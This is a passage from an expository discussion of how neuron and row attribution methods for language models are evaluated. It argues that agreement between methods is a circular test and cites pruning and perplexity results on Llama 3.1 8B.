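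Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby". Suppose methods A and B choose the same wrong neurons, while C chooses the right ones and shares none with them. A and B each get an AvgOverlap of 0.5, and C gets 0. Adding another copy of A raises the score of every wrong method to 0.67 and leaves C at 0. Their comparison includes three closely related classifiers, and lasso and elastic net shared up to 64% of their neurons. Treating the majority as correct is as circular as treating one method's ranking as ground truth.

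In Eswar and colleagues' results for the attention rows of Llama 3.1 8B, rankings by weight size, mean activation and the product of weight and activation size agreed with one another at an average Jaccard index of about 0.72. The attribution methods agreed slightly less, at 0.63 to 0.68, yet did far better when the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked rows. A vote among all of these methods could therefore have favoured the group that did worse in this test.

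Two effective methods can also produce different rankings, so low agreement alone doesn't show that either has failed. Eswar and colleagues used relevance propagation and integrated gradients to choose rows whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests. The top 1% of the two rankings had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06, but removing either set produced refusals. On hate-related requests, removing the rows chosen by relevance propagation gave a refusal rate of 81%, compared with 27% for removing random rows from the same layers.

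Voting can still help build a ranking that researchers then test by other means. Eswar and colleagues combined the relevance propagation and integrated gradients rankings with a Borda count and again zeroed the lowest 30% of rows. Perplexity was 66.1, compared with 97.8 for integrated gradients alone and 830.4 for relevance propagation alone. Combining relevance propagation with a shuffled integrated gradients ranking lowered perplexity to 119, so most of the improvement over relevance propagation alone did not require the two methods to agree on which rows mattered.
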